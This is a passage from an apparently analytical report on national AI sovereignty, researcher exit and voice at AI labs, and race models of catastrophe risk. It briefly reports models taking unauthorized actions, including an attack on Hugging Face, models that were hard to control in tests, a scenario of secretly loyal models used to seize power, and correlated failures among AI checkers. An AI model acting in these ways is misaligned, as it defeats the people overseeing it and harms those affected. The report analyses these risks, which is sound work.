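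Moving existing services out of a foreign cloud is slower. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) explains that an essential public service may have to rewrite its applications for another provider's interface, transfer large datasets, replace the systems that check users' identities and monitor faults, rebuild any customized models, and retrain staff. It has to do all this while the service keeps running. A ministry may have the legal right to leave but be unable to do so without interrupting pensions or hospital bookings.

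American cloud companies have responded with products that promise more control. Meinhardt and colleagues sort them into three types:

- **The American company runs the cloud**, but software keeps data in the country and can let customers hold the encryption keys. The company remains subject to American law.
- **A local company runs the cloud** on American technology. In France, S3NS, which the defense company Thales controls, uses Google's technology, and Bleu uses Microsoft's. This makes it harder for American authorities to demand data.
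- **The cloud is disconnected** from the supplier's network and sometimes from the internet. Defense and intelligence agencies use this type because a supplier can't easily switch it off remotely.

All three depend on an American supplier for later versions of the technology. The survey found that sovereignty products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence. A country that buys an AI factory to escape Microsoft becomes more dependent on Nvidia, and switching to a rival's chips would require rewriting much of its code. By June 2026, OpenAI had 18 national partnerships, about half of them involving its Stargate data center project. It had also shelved the British part of Stargate, so a country can be cut off from a sovereignty product too.

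All the smaller local suppliers in the survey also depended on foreign chip designs, factories, clouds or models. Sovereign Australia AI plans Australian data centers and an Australian model but relies on Nvidia's chips. These companies seem to use "sovereign" to mean that a system runs in the country under its laws.

The survey covers only five large companies and a sample of smaller ones, and it relies on public information. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all given money to the Stanford institute that published it, though they are unlikely to have wanted this conclusion. The products do solve some problems. A locally run cloud gives real protection to a hospital worried about American access to patient records, but almost none to a ministry worried about losing access to new chips.

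### Models and applications

Models are much easier to replace, because a government can download an open-weight one and keep it, though it gets a weaker model. According to The News International, DeepSeek researchers estimated internally in October that they were roughly three to six months behind the best American models.

Outsiders can't easily check that estimate, because some of the strongest closed models go only to selected customers, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 did. For most public services, a model that nobody can withdraw is worth a lag of three to six months. But the lag stays small only if some laboratory keeps releasing new weights. Chinese laboratories have kept up partly through distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September, Anthropic disclosed that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected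 distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI.

Better defenses against distillation have slowed some of this work. Z.AI planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but missed the date partly because of these defenses, one person familiar with the matter told Reuters. The new chip rule could delay the release into 2027. DeepSeek's researchers thought their lag could reach nine months if they lost distillation entirely. These are insiders' estimates, but they suggest that losing access to the outputs of American models hurts these labs about as much as losing some American chips.

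Applications are the easiest layer to leave. Sarvam, for example, builds voice assistants on its own models, which process speech on Indian servers. A government can usually replace a drafting tool or chatbot in weeks or months if a standard protocol connects it to other systems. Applications tied to one model are harder to replace. OpenAI's national partnerships adapt ChatGPT to a country's language and public services, but the customer can't inspect the underlying model or move it elsewhere, so a ministry that leaves OpenAI has to replace both the application and the model.

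### Kazakhstan's mix of suppliers

Kazakhstan's position is closer than China's to what most countries can manage. Its two main Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, build on weights that Meta published. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200s, and Google has agreed to run part of its cloud from Astana. RUSI describes a much larger project in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz, where the government plans a $10 billion site with 100,000 Nvidia processors. An American developer is a partner, and the AI minister plans to have 186 megawatts of capacity running in 2027.

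Kazakhstan has therefore left very little of the American stack. It can keep the models it has, but it needs new weights from abroad to get better ones. China trains its own models, runs its own clouds, and relies on American chips mainly for the largest training runs. Kazakhstan relies on American chips for all its AI work, although it belongs to both the American and the Chinese AI groups.

The November rule also limits what Kazakhstan can do with its planned site. The government wants AI to become an export industry, and its largest neighboring market for computing power is China. Kazakhstan would reach the new limit by renting Chinese companies about 330 Blackwell chips, about a third of one percent of the 100,000 planned. By joining the American supply chain initiative and hosting American chips, it therefore loses many of its likely customers.

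### Will only the hardware split?

A commentary in Caixin Global, a Chinese business publication, argues that the AI stack will divide at the bottom and stay open at the top. Governments can count chips and stop them at a border, but nobody can recall published weights, and distillation leaves almost no trace. The commentary calls this the worst combination because the world would pay for two chip industries and duplicate data centers, and neither side would gain the security it wanted.

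The November rule that tightened US chip controls also removed the export category that the Biden administration had created for model weights. Some US officials would instead like to block Chinese models at home. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites a July Axios report that Kimi K3 had revived efforts at such a ban. According to Axios, American companies increasingly use Chinese models because they are cheaper and nearly as good. A ban would be hard to enforce against a company that keeps a copy of a model on its own servers.

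Distillation is easier to detect than the commentary suggests, however. Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges to particular companies, and its defenses and OpenAI's delayed a flagship model, though they did not stop distillation altogether. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Moonshot changed its sources after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. Distillation will be much harder for Moonshot if Google and Meta add similar safeguards.

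By late 2026, Chinese and American AI hardware was still not fully separate. Chinese laboratories were training on Nvidia chips abroad, Nvidia could sell H200s in China, and Huawei was supplying part of the rest. The November rule pushes the two countries toward separate hardware, but Washington has reversed its chip policy several times since 2022 and may do so again.

The two layers are also connected, because every open-weight model has to be trained on chips. Published copies of Kimi K3 will keep circulating whatever happens to the chip trade. But if a split in hardware means Moonshot needs a year instead of six months to produce its next model, everyone who relies on its weights, including American companies, has to wait longer. Such a split could therefore leave the world with fewer good models to copy, even though copying them would be as easy as before.

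### How one layer weakens a threat at another

Suppose a ministry rents an American model and the supplier worsens the terms. The ministry threatens to move to a domestic model that runs on American chips. In the game from the theory section, the threat is credible only if E, the value of leaving, is above zero. Let E be 0.3 if the ministry can keep buying chips, and −1 if the US government responds by withholding them. If the ministry sees a 30 percent chance of this, its expected E is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × (−1) = −0.09. Its threat is therefore not credible, and the supplier can ignore the complaint even though the domestic model is good enough.

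Washington doesn't have to threaten anything for this to happen, because only the ministry's own estimate of the risk matters. The threat fails once that estimate rises above about 23 percent. The June 2026 cut-off and the November rule have probably raised such estimates in many countries, including some that neither measure targeted.

Reducing the damage from a chip cut-off helps more than improving the domestic model. Raising the model's value from 0.3 to 0.4 still leaves the expected E at −0.02. García-Herrero and Dutta propose that dependent countries pool enough computing power to keep critical services running during a disruption, so that they could withstand a withdrawal and negotiate their way back. If such a reserve reduced the loss from −1 to −0.2, the expected E would be 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × (−0.2) = 0.15, and the threat would stay credible until the risk of a cut-off reached 60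 percent.

A country can build a reserve of spare processors from American chips, because export controls stop new deliveries but don't switch off chips already installed. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 in one evening, but a country cut off from Nvidia would fall behind over several years as its chips aged. A government that wants better terms for a rented model may therefore gain more from a few thousand spare processors than from spending the same money on a slightly better model of its own.

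## Do researchers change AI laboratories more by leaving or by staying?

AI laboratories depend on experienced researchers as much as on chips, and both are scarce. In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Belfield applied Hirschman's idea of voice to these researchers. He argued that they had unusual bargaining power because a laboratory cannot run with only a few of them and replacements are hard to find.

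His best example is Google. In April 2018, 3,000 employees signed a letter opposing Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and in June the company said it would not renew the contract. Within months, staff were fighting another project, a censored search engine for China. Two of them wrote that opposing one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

Staff find disputes about AI safety harder to win than a dispute over one contract, because they are objecting to how fast the laboratory builds its main product, which the company can't drop.

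### The founding of Anthropic

Dario Amodei, whose team built GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, spent about three years arguing with its leaders before he left. According to a Wall Street Journal account republished by To Vima, he considered quitting in 2017 after a colleague suggested selling artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, including Russia and China. In 2018 he agreed to stay on Sam Altman's promise that Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of the founders, would not be in charge. He then learned that Altman had also told the two men they could fire Altman if he did badly.

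Late in 2020 Altman asked Amodei to stay. Amodei answered that to stay he would have to report directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. Within weeks he left with his sister Daniela, OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy, and about ten colleagues, including the lead engineer of GPT-3 and the policy director. Their new company, Anthropic, had raised $124 million by June 2021 (AI Business, *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*, 2021).

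Safety was only one cause of the split. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that his group did not think OpenAI's leaders were taking the risks seriously. The Journal describes quarrels over power and credit, such as his anger at learning late that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama.

In June 2026, Amodei asked why anyone would argue with people they don't trust and whose vision they don't share (Business Today, 2026). The game in the theory section leaves out trust because it assumes that an institution's concessions are permanent. Amodei had secured a promise in 2018 but soon doubted it, which makes his demand to report to the board easier to understand.

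There is little sign that losing these people made OpenAI more cautious. It kept building products with Microsoft and released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### The week OpenAI's staff threatened to leave

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They wanted the three directors opposed to Altman's return to reinstate him and resign. Sutskever, who had helped fire him, signed too.

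The next day the board agreed to take Altman back. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. In a message that OpenAI published, Altman told the staff that the company had not lost a single employee.

The OpenAI staff's threat to leave is an unusually clear case of such a threat working. Microsoft had promised a job to anyone who came, so the staff had little to lose by leaving, and OpenAI could hardly have operated without 97 percent of its employees. Amodei's group got much less in 2020 because OpenAI could carry on without eleven people.

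But the staff did not use their power for safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to review Altman's firing, found that the old board had acted because it no longer trusted him. According to OpenAI's summary, concerns about product safety or the pace of development played no part. The directors who commissioned the review had an interest in calming the dispute, though the review also found that the old board had acted within its rights. Whatever the motive for the firing, the employees overturned a decision by the one body that could dismiss the chief executive. Many of them also owned shares that the crisis might have made worthless.

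Over the same weekend, according to Sutskever, the board and Anthropic's leaders discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. As happened with GCC, the group that left would have taken over the original. The talks soon failed because of practical obstacles.

### The 2024 resignations and the right to warn

In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI. They had led its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to products, and he soon joined Anthropic. OpenAI dissolved the team and set up a Safety and Security Committee. VentureBeat noted that the committee included many of the company's own directors.

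On June 4, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies for four commitments:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by withholding pay they have already earned;
- to create an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
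- to let staff discuss risks openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had created an anonymous hotline in March, but a company hotline doesn't reach regulators or outside experts. The signatories also said that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but much of what worried them was legal.

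The letter's signatures support its complaint about fear of retaliation. Seven people signed openly, and six of them had left the company they were warning about. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI were all anonymous. People at OpenAI apparently had to leave before they could complain in public under their own names, whereas Hirschman treated exit and voice as alternatives. Complaining after leaving had also been risky, because until May 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements let it cancel the vested shares of former staff who criticized it. About two weeks before the letter, after the press reported these terms, OpenAI released former staff from them.

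California has since granted part of what the signatories wanted. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers, even if the company has broken no law. Under the act, a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and it does not cover disclosures to the public.

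The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who go public after the authorities have failed to act, but only if they are reporting a breach of the law. An American researcher who warns newspapers about something dangerous but legal still has little legal protection.

### Dissent in 2026

Early 2026 went badly for people trying to change laboratories from inside. In February OpenAI dismantled its mission alignment team, which was meant to ensure that advanced AI benefits everyone (Axios, *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*, 2026). Later that month more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter backing Anthropic in its contract dispute with the Pentagon (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). Hours after the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply models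 for classified networks (Axios, *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, 2026). OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics think the agreement permits a wide range of military uses.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories, and the programmer Simon Willison gives a total of 1,324. When chief executives sign alongside their staff, unresponsive management is no longer the obstacle. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that a slowdown may be needed but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

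That summer, OpenAI delayed its Astra model because of possible critical cybersecurity risks. OpenAI and Anthropic also took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had taken unauthorized actions, including an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, attributes the pauses partly to the pressure behind the July statement. But the incidents alone were reason enough to pause and investigate, and on August 28 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

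On September 7 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first". Two Anthropic team leaders who were staying then backed much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that the more senior an employee is, the more concerned they are. Coxon's exit prompted others to speak up while staying, as exit did in Leipzig in 1989.

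For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, the Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that by November many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, because the models had been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted to keep future models inside the companies or stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profit first.

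Two dozen sources are enough to show that the debate exists, but not how many employees are on each side. The companies did not dismiss the concerns. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that the company might slow down or hold back, and that it had already delayed one model's early training to improve security.

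### Have the most worried already left?

Hirschman warned that the members who care most may leave first and take the best criticism with them. OpenAI fits this pattern. It lost its vice president of safety and policy in 2020 and both leaders of its superalignment team in 2024. Several of them went to Anthropic, the better alternative that Hirschman's theory requires. Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16 percent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all tech workers.

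Staying did not obviously weaken the critics who remained, though. Three years after the Anthropic group left, OpenAI's chief scientist helped remove its chief executive. Six years after, hundreds of laboratory employees were signing petitions, and OpenAI was delaying a model, Astra. In the same month, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). That comparison is only suggestive, since Astra may simply have been the riskier model.

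New people probably replaced the old critics, and more capable models gave everyone more to worry about. Either effect could hide any damage the departures did. The warning can't be properly tested without a measure of what OpenAI's staff believed before and after 2020.

A different warning from Hirschman seems to fit Anthropic better. He noticed that officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War stayed in government because they believed things would be worse without them, and that this reasoning kept them quiet as the policy deteriorated. Marks similarly says that companies keep building systems they fear because less responsible competitors would build them anyway. Unlike the officials, Marks and Hubinger said so in public, and they kept their jobs.

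Anthropic's stock market listing in November may make leaving easier. Employees whose wealth is in shares they can't sell have a strong reason to stay, and once they can sell, they can threaten to leave more credibly. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that the company is already losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it.

### Does a safety-minded rival help?

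Anthropic's founders had a theory of how leaving would change the companies they left. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach divides it into two claims. The first is that powerful AI is coming anyway, so safety-minded laboratories should be at the frontier. The second is that competition on safety would lead rivals to improve too, in a "race to the top".

The best evidence for the race to the top is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. According to The Decoder, Amodei has said that the policy gave people inside other companies "permission" to argue for something similar. If he is right, the departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI strengthened the voice of people who stayed.

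Amodei has a stake in this account, however, and he is describing arguments inside companies he doesn't run. The testing organization now called METR was also promoting such policies to several laboratories, and the British government asked companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. Rivals might have written similar documents at about the same time without Anthropic.

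Amodei also says that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for roughly six months in 2022 because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. The race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so Anthropic's decision delayed it by at most a few months. Critics such as Coxon argue that Anthropic has since become one of the main competitors. OpenAI now competes with a company that its own former staff built, and each can cite the other as a reason not to stop. The Pentagon dispute offers evidence for both sides. Anthropic's refusal gave employees elsewhere an example to rally around, but the military got its models from OpenAI the same day.

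Nobody knows what would have happened if the group had stayed. They might have made OpenAI more careful, although they had tried for three years and were not satisfied. They might equally have made it faster, since they included the people who built GPT-3. Google would have competed with OpenAI in either case. Three episodes are also too few to settle whether leaving or staying changes a laboratory more, especially since all of them centered on one company and Sutskever played a part in each.

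## Does having more independent developers raise or lower the danger?

The number of developers grows when researchers leave a laboratory to found another, or when a government decides to train its own frontier model. Several researchers have modeled this mathematically, and they mostly find that it raises the risk of a disaster. But their models leave out much of what people hope to gain from having several developers, such as less concentrated power and independent checks.

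### The racing model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Four numbers matter:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ. A large μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
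- e is the enmity between teams, from 0 (nobody minds who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, a team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so this raises the team's expected payoff by ε × s × e/μ. But with n teams, it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en), so the chance of a disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ/(en) is above 1, every team chooses complete safety.

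With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety of 0.5, and the chance of a disaster is 50 percent. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 percent. Each of the five wins only a fifth of the time, so its own carelessness harms it less often, but cutting safety improves its chance of winning just as much as before.

The table applies the formulas to μ = 1 and adds the cases in which teams know more.

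| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams lowers the risk in every case. Knowledge of rivals' progress raises it, because a leader who knows that a rival is close gives up safety to stay ahead, and a close rival is more likely when there are more teams.

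Extra teams can also make the race safer. If capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats four others. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a careless team that finishes second is harmless. Every team draws its capability from the same range, so a newcomer is as likely to win as anyone else. Teams also choose their safety level once, with no regulator and no chance to react to each other.

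### What newer models change

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained that a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). With few firms, more computing power for each can lower the risk, because they spend part of it on safety.

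In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* likewise argues that if development goes twice as fast, researchers can use each generation of AI for safety work for only half as long.

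| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 53% |
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 75% |
| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 81% |
| Three, one of which almost stops | 35% (each of the other two) | 57% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.06% | 6% |
| Three under a common rule that may delay them by a year at most | 7.7% | 47% |

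The 75 percent is an assumption Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the value of a head start so that three laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. The other rows show how the risk changes from that starting point, and the direction of the changes is more believable than the numbers. If the risk with three racing laboratories is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent.

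Gan's model keeps the industry's total risk at any given pace the same however many laboratories there are. Adding laboratories raises the risk only because each one considers a smaller share of the danger it causes and has more rivals to take the prize from. When Gan instead gave every laboratory its own fixed danger, laboratories could slow down as their number grew, but the total risk still rose in the cases Gan calculated.

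The race also depends on laboratories keeping their findings to themselves. If every laboratory published its capability research immediately, nobody could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real open releases come late and leave much of the research private. Immediate publication would also share the findings with foreign rivals.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change how fast they develop AI at any time. A shared disaster becomes more likely as the leader gets further ahead of what safety research can handle. If that risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible. Hidden progress makes pausing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices.

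This seems to contradict the 2013 result that the danger rises when teams know more about their rivals. But in Armstrong's 2013 model, teams learn about their rivals and then choose once, whereas firms in the newer model can respond when a rival speeds up. The newer assumption is closer to how laboratories behave, which makes secrecy one of the more worrying features of building AI separately.

### Do national AI programs add racers?

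Few national programs fit these models' definition of a racer. In the 2013 model, when all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's level of safety depends only on its lead over the second-place team, so a team that is sure to finish seventh has no effect. South Korea's best model scored about three-quarters as high as the leading model in August 2026, and most other governments spend much less than South Korea. However, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between the United States and China, acknowledges that smaller states may belong in the race too.

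National programs affect the race mainly through money, so even a program whose own model is weak can be part of it. Nvidia reportedly earns about 14 percent of its revenue from these programs, which helps pay for the next generation of chips that the leading laboratories also use. OpenAI's 18 national partnerships bring it customers. However, a government that buys 10,000 processors during a shortage leaves fewer for the leading laboratories.

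The political effect is harder to measure. A government that has promised voters a national model has a reason to oppose any international limit on training, even if its own program would never reach the limit. It may also tolerate shortcuts on safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game in which players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Students' choices in a game are weak evidence of how ministries behave, but the result matches the 2013 model, in which weak teams that know their own capability take the most risks.

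In that model, a careless developer who falls behind does no harm because only the winner's AI matters. In practice, a weaker AI can still do damage. When Anthropic tested the software flaws behind the June cut-off, several less capable models also found them. Lagging developers may therefore add little to the danger of losing control of the most advanced AI but a good deal to the danger of misuse.

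Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a public project could reduce the risk if it put safety before speed, because private rivals would then behave more cautiously. UChicago Harris says Switzerland is advancing a similar approach. If this refers to Apertus, the Swiss university model, the example is doubtful, because frontier laboratories have little reason to slow down for a competitor they don't expect to win.

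### One Western project or several

The strongest argument for having several developers concerns power. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough note from the research group Forethought, considers what would happen if the West combined its AGI development in a single project.

A single project that replaced several laboratories would have more resources than any of them, and no Western rival with the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would fall further behind it. It would also work more closely with the US government, leaving fewer independent centers of power. In the worst case, a small group could use the AI to seize permanent control. The group could train the models to be secretly loyal to it, and few outsiders could find out.

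A government could reduce these dangers by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or by limiting what the project may do. But Forethought points out that leaders could reverse these policies, whereas a company facing competitors has to sell its products to survive.

Merging the laboratories would probably reduce racing among them. The effect on the race with China is less clear, because pooled computing power could give the United States a bigger lead, and so more time to pause, but China might pool its own. A project created to beat China would also be politically hard to pause. The effect on security is also uncertain, because one project would have fewer systems to protect but would attract more determined spies. Forethought concludes that nobody should be confident either way, but its best guess is that centralizing would do more harm than good because it would concentrate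 power.

That judgment rests partly on the claim that governments could regulate the worst effects of racing among several Western laboratories. Two years later they have not done so. In September 2026 Nvidia and five leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary and, as Gan notes, does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

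The argument about power has held up better, and Hirschman's theory adds to it. OpenAI's employees could threaten to leave in 2023 because Microsoft had offered them jobs, and Jan Leike could resign in 2024 and keep working on safety at Anthropic. Researchers in a single Western project would have almost nowhere else to go, so its managers could ignore them more easily. But a second laboratory is not always a check, since OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon after Anthropic refused.

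Some arrangements fall between a single project and unrestrained competition. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that rival laboratories work together on safety research. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines a project that several governments run jointly. Such a project would leave one developer but divide control over it.

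### Do separately built models fail separately?

Suppose each of five developers has a 5 percent chance of releasing a model with a serious hidden flaw. If the flaws are independent, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one model is flawed, but only about a one in three million chance that all five are. If the developers all make the same mistakes, both chances are 5 percent. Independent failures are therefore worse when a single failure is enough for a catastrophe, and better when the other models can detect the failure or take over the work.

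The case for varied designs assumes that different developers' models fail independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this using several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when different companies built them.

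Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had chosen independently, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 percent received none.

Other tests support the same conclusion. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that for 98 percent of the questions, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer. A majority vote of the models was right only 84 percent of the time, while the best single model was right about 90 percent of the time.

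This matters for oversight because developers increasingly use one model to check another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If each accepts a fraction p of false claims and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both accept p² + ρ × p(1 − p) of them. If p is 0.2, both checkers would accept 4 percent of false claims when their errors are independent and 9.8 percent when the correlation is 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found within model families by one method. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation to 0.26, which gives 8.2 percent. Halving each checker's error rate would help far more, cutting the figure to about 4 percent even with a correlation of 0.36.

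Pairs from different families did no better in the measured results. Both members accepted 8.9 percent of false claims in different-family pairs, compared with 9.8 percent in same-family pairs, and a second method showed a small difference in the opposite direction.

National models probably add even less variety than these averages suggest. Singapore's later SEA-LION models and Abu Dhabi's K2 Think build on other developers' weights, and Moonshot trains on the answers of American models. Switzerland's Apertus is more likely to be independent because its developers trained it from scratch. These studies cover only factual questions, forecasts and hiring, and nobody has measured whether different companies' models would also escape human control or hide their intentions in the same way.

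Similar designs may also make the race worse. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms deciding whether to release a product early, before they know it is safe. Releasing early helps a firm take customers from its rival only if both products turn out to be safe, which is more likely when the products are similar. The firms may also make the opposite mistake, each waiting for the other to test the market.

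Having several suppliers still protects customers against losing one, as it did in the June cut-off, even if the suppliers' models make the same mistakes.

### One rule-maker or many

The number of developers and the number of rule-makers can change separately. A new laboratory in California adds only a developer, for example, while WAICO, the Chinese-led organization, adds only a rule-making body.

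In Gan's model, a common rule can reduce the danger more than cutting the number of laboratories. Going from three laboratories to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent, while a common rule for all three lowers it to 6 percent. But the rule has to be very strict. If it can delay the laboratories by at most a year, the risk is 47 percent, not much better than with one fewer laboratory. The rule also has to bind every laboratory, because restraint by one achieves only about a quarter of the benefit.

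A new developer's location therefore matters. A single American law could cover another frontier laboratory in California, but covering one in Seoul would also require Korean law or an international agreement. If national programs ever reached the frontier, they would be harder to slow down than the same number of American startups.

A separate dispute is whether one international body should make the rules. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, examined this using the history of trade and environmental agreements. A central body can prevent contradictions between policies. For example, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, long encouraged the use of chemicals that turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and no higher authority could reconcile it with climate policy. One body is also cheaper for small states and civil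 society groups, which can't send delegates everywhere.

Central bodies are slow to build, however. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 percent cut in tariffs, and a later round among 125 parties took 91 months. Strict rules keep powerful states out, so a body that wants everyone to join needs mild rules that achieve little. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, and its failure would affect everyone, whereas many small bodies would all have to fail at once to do the same damage. Cihon and colleagues worried most about creating a badly designed organization that governments could not replace, which they thought could be worse than having no central body.

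When there are many bodies, governments can choose the one that suits them. Wealthy countries did this with intellectual property, moving it from a UN trade body to a specialized agency and then to the World Trade Organization, over the protests of poorer countries. Cihon and colleagues call this forum shopping, and in Hirschman's terms it is exit. It mostly favors the strong, though weaker states and campaigners have used it too. Supporters of a ban on landmines, for example, took the issue to a new forum and got a treaty.

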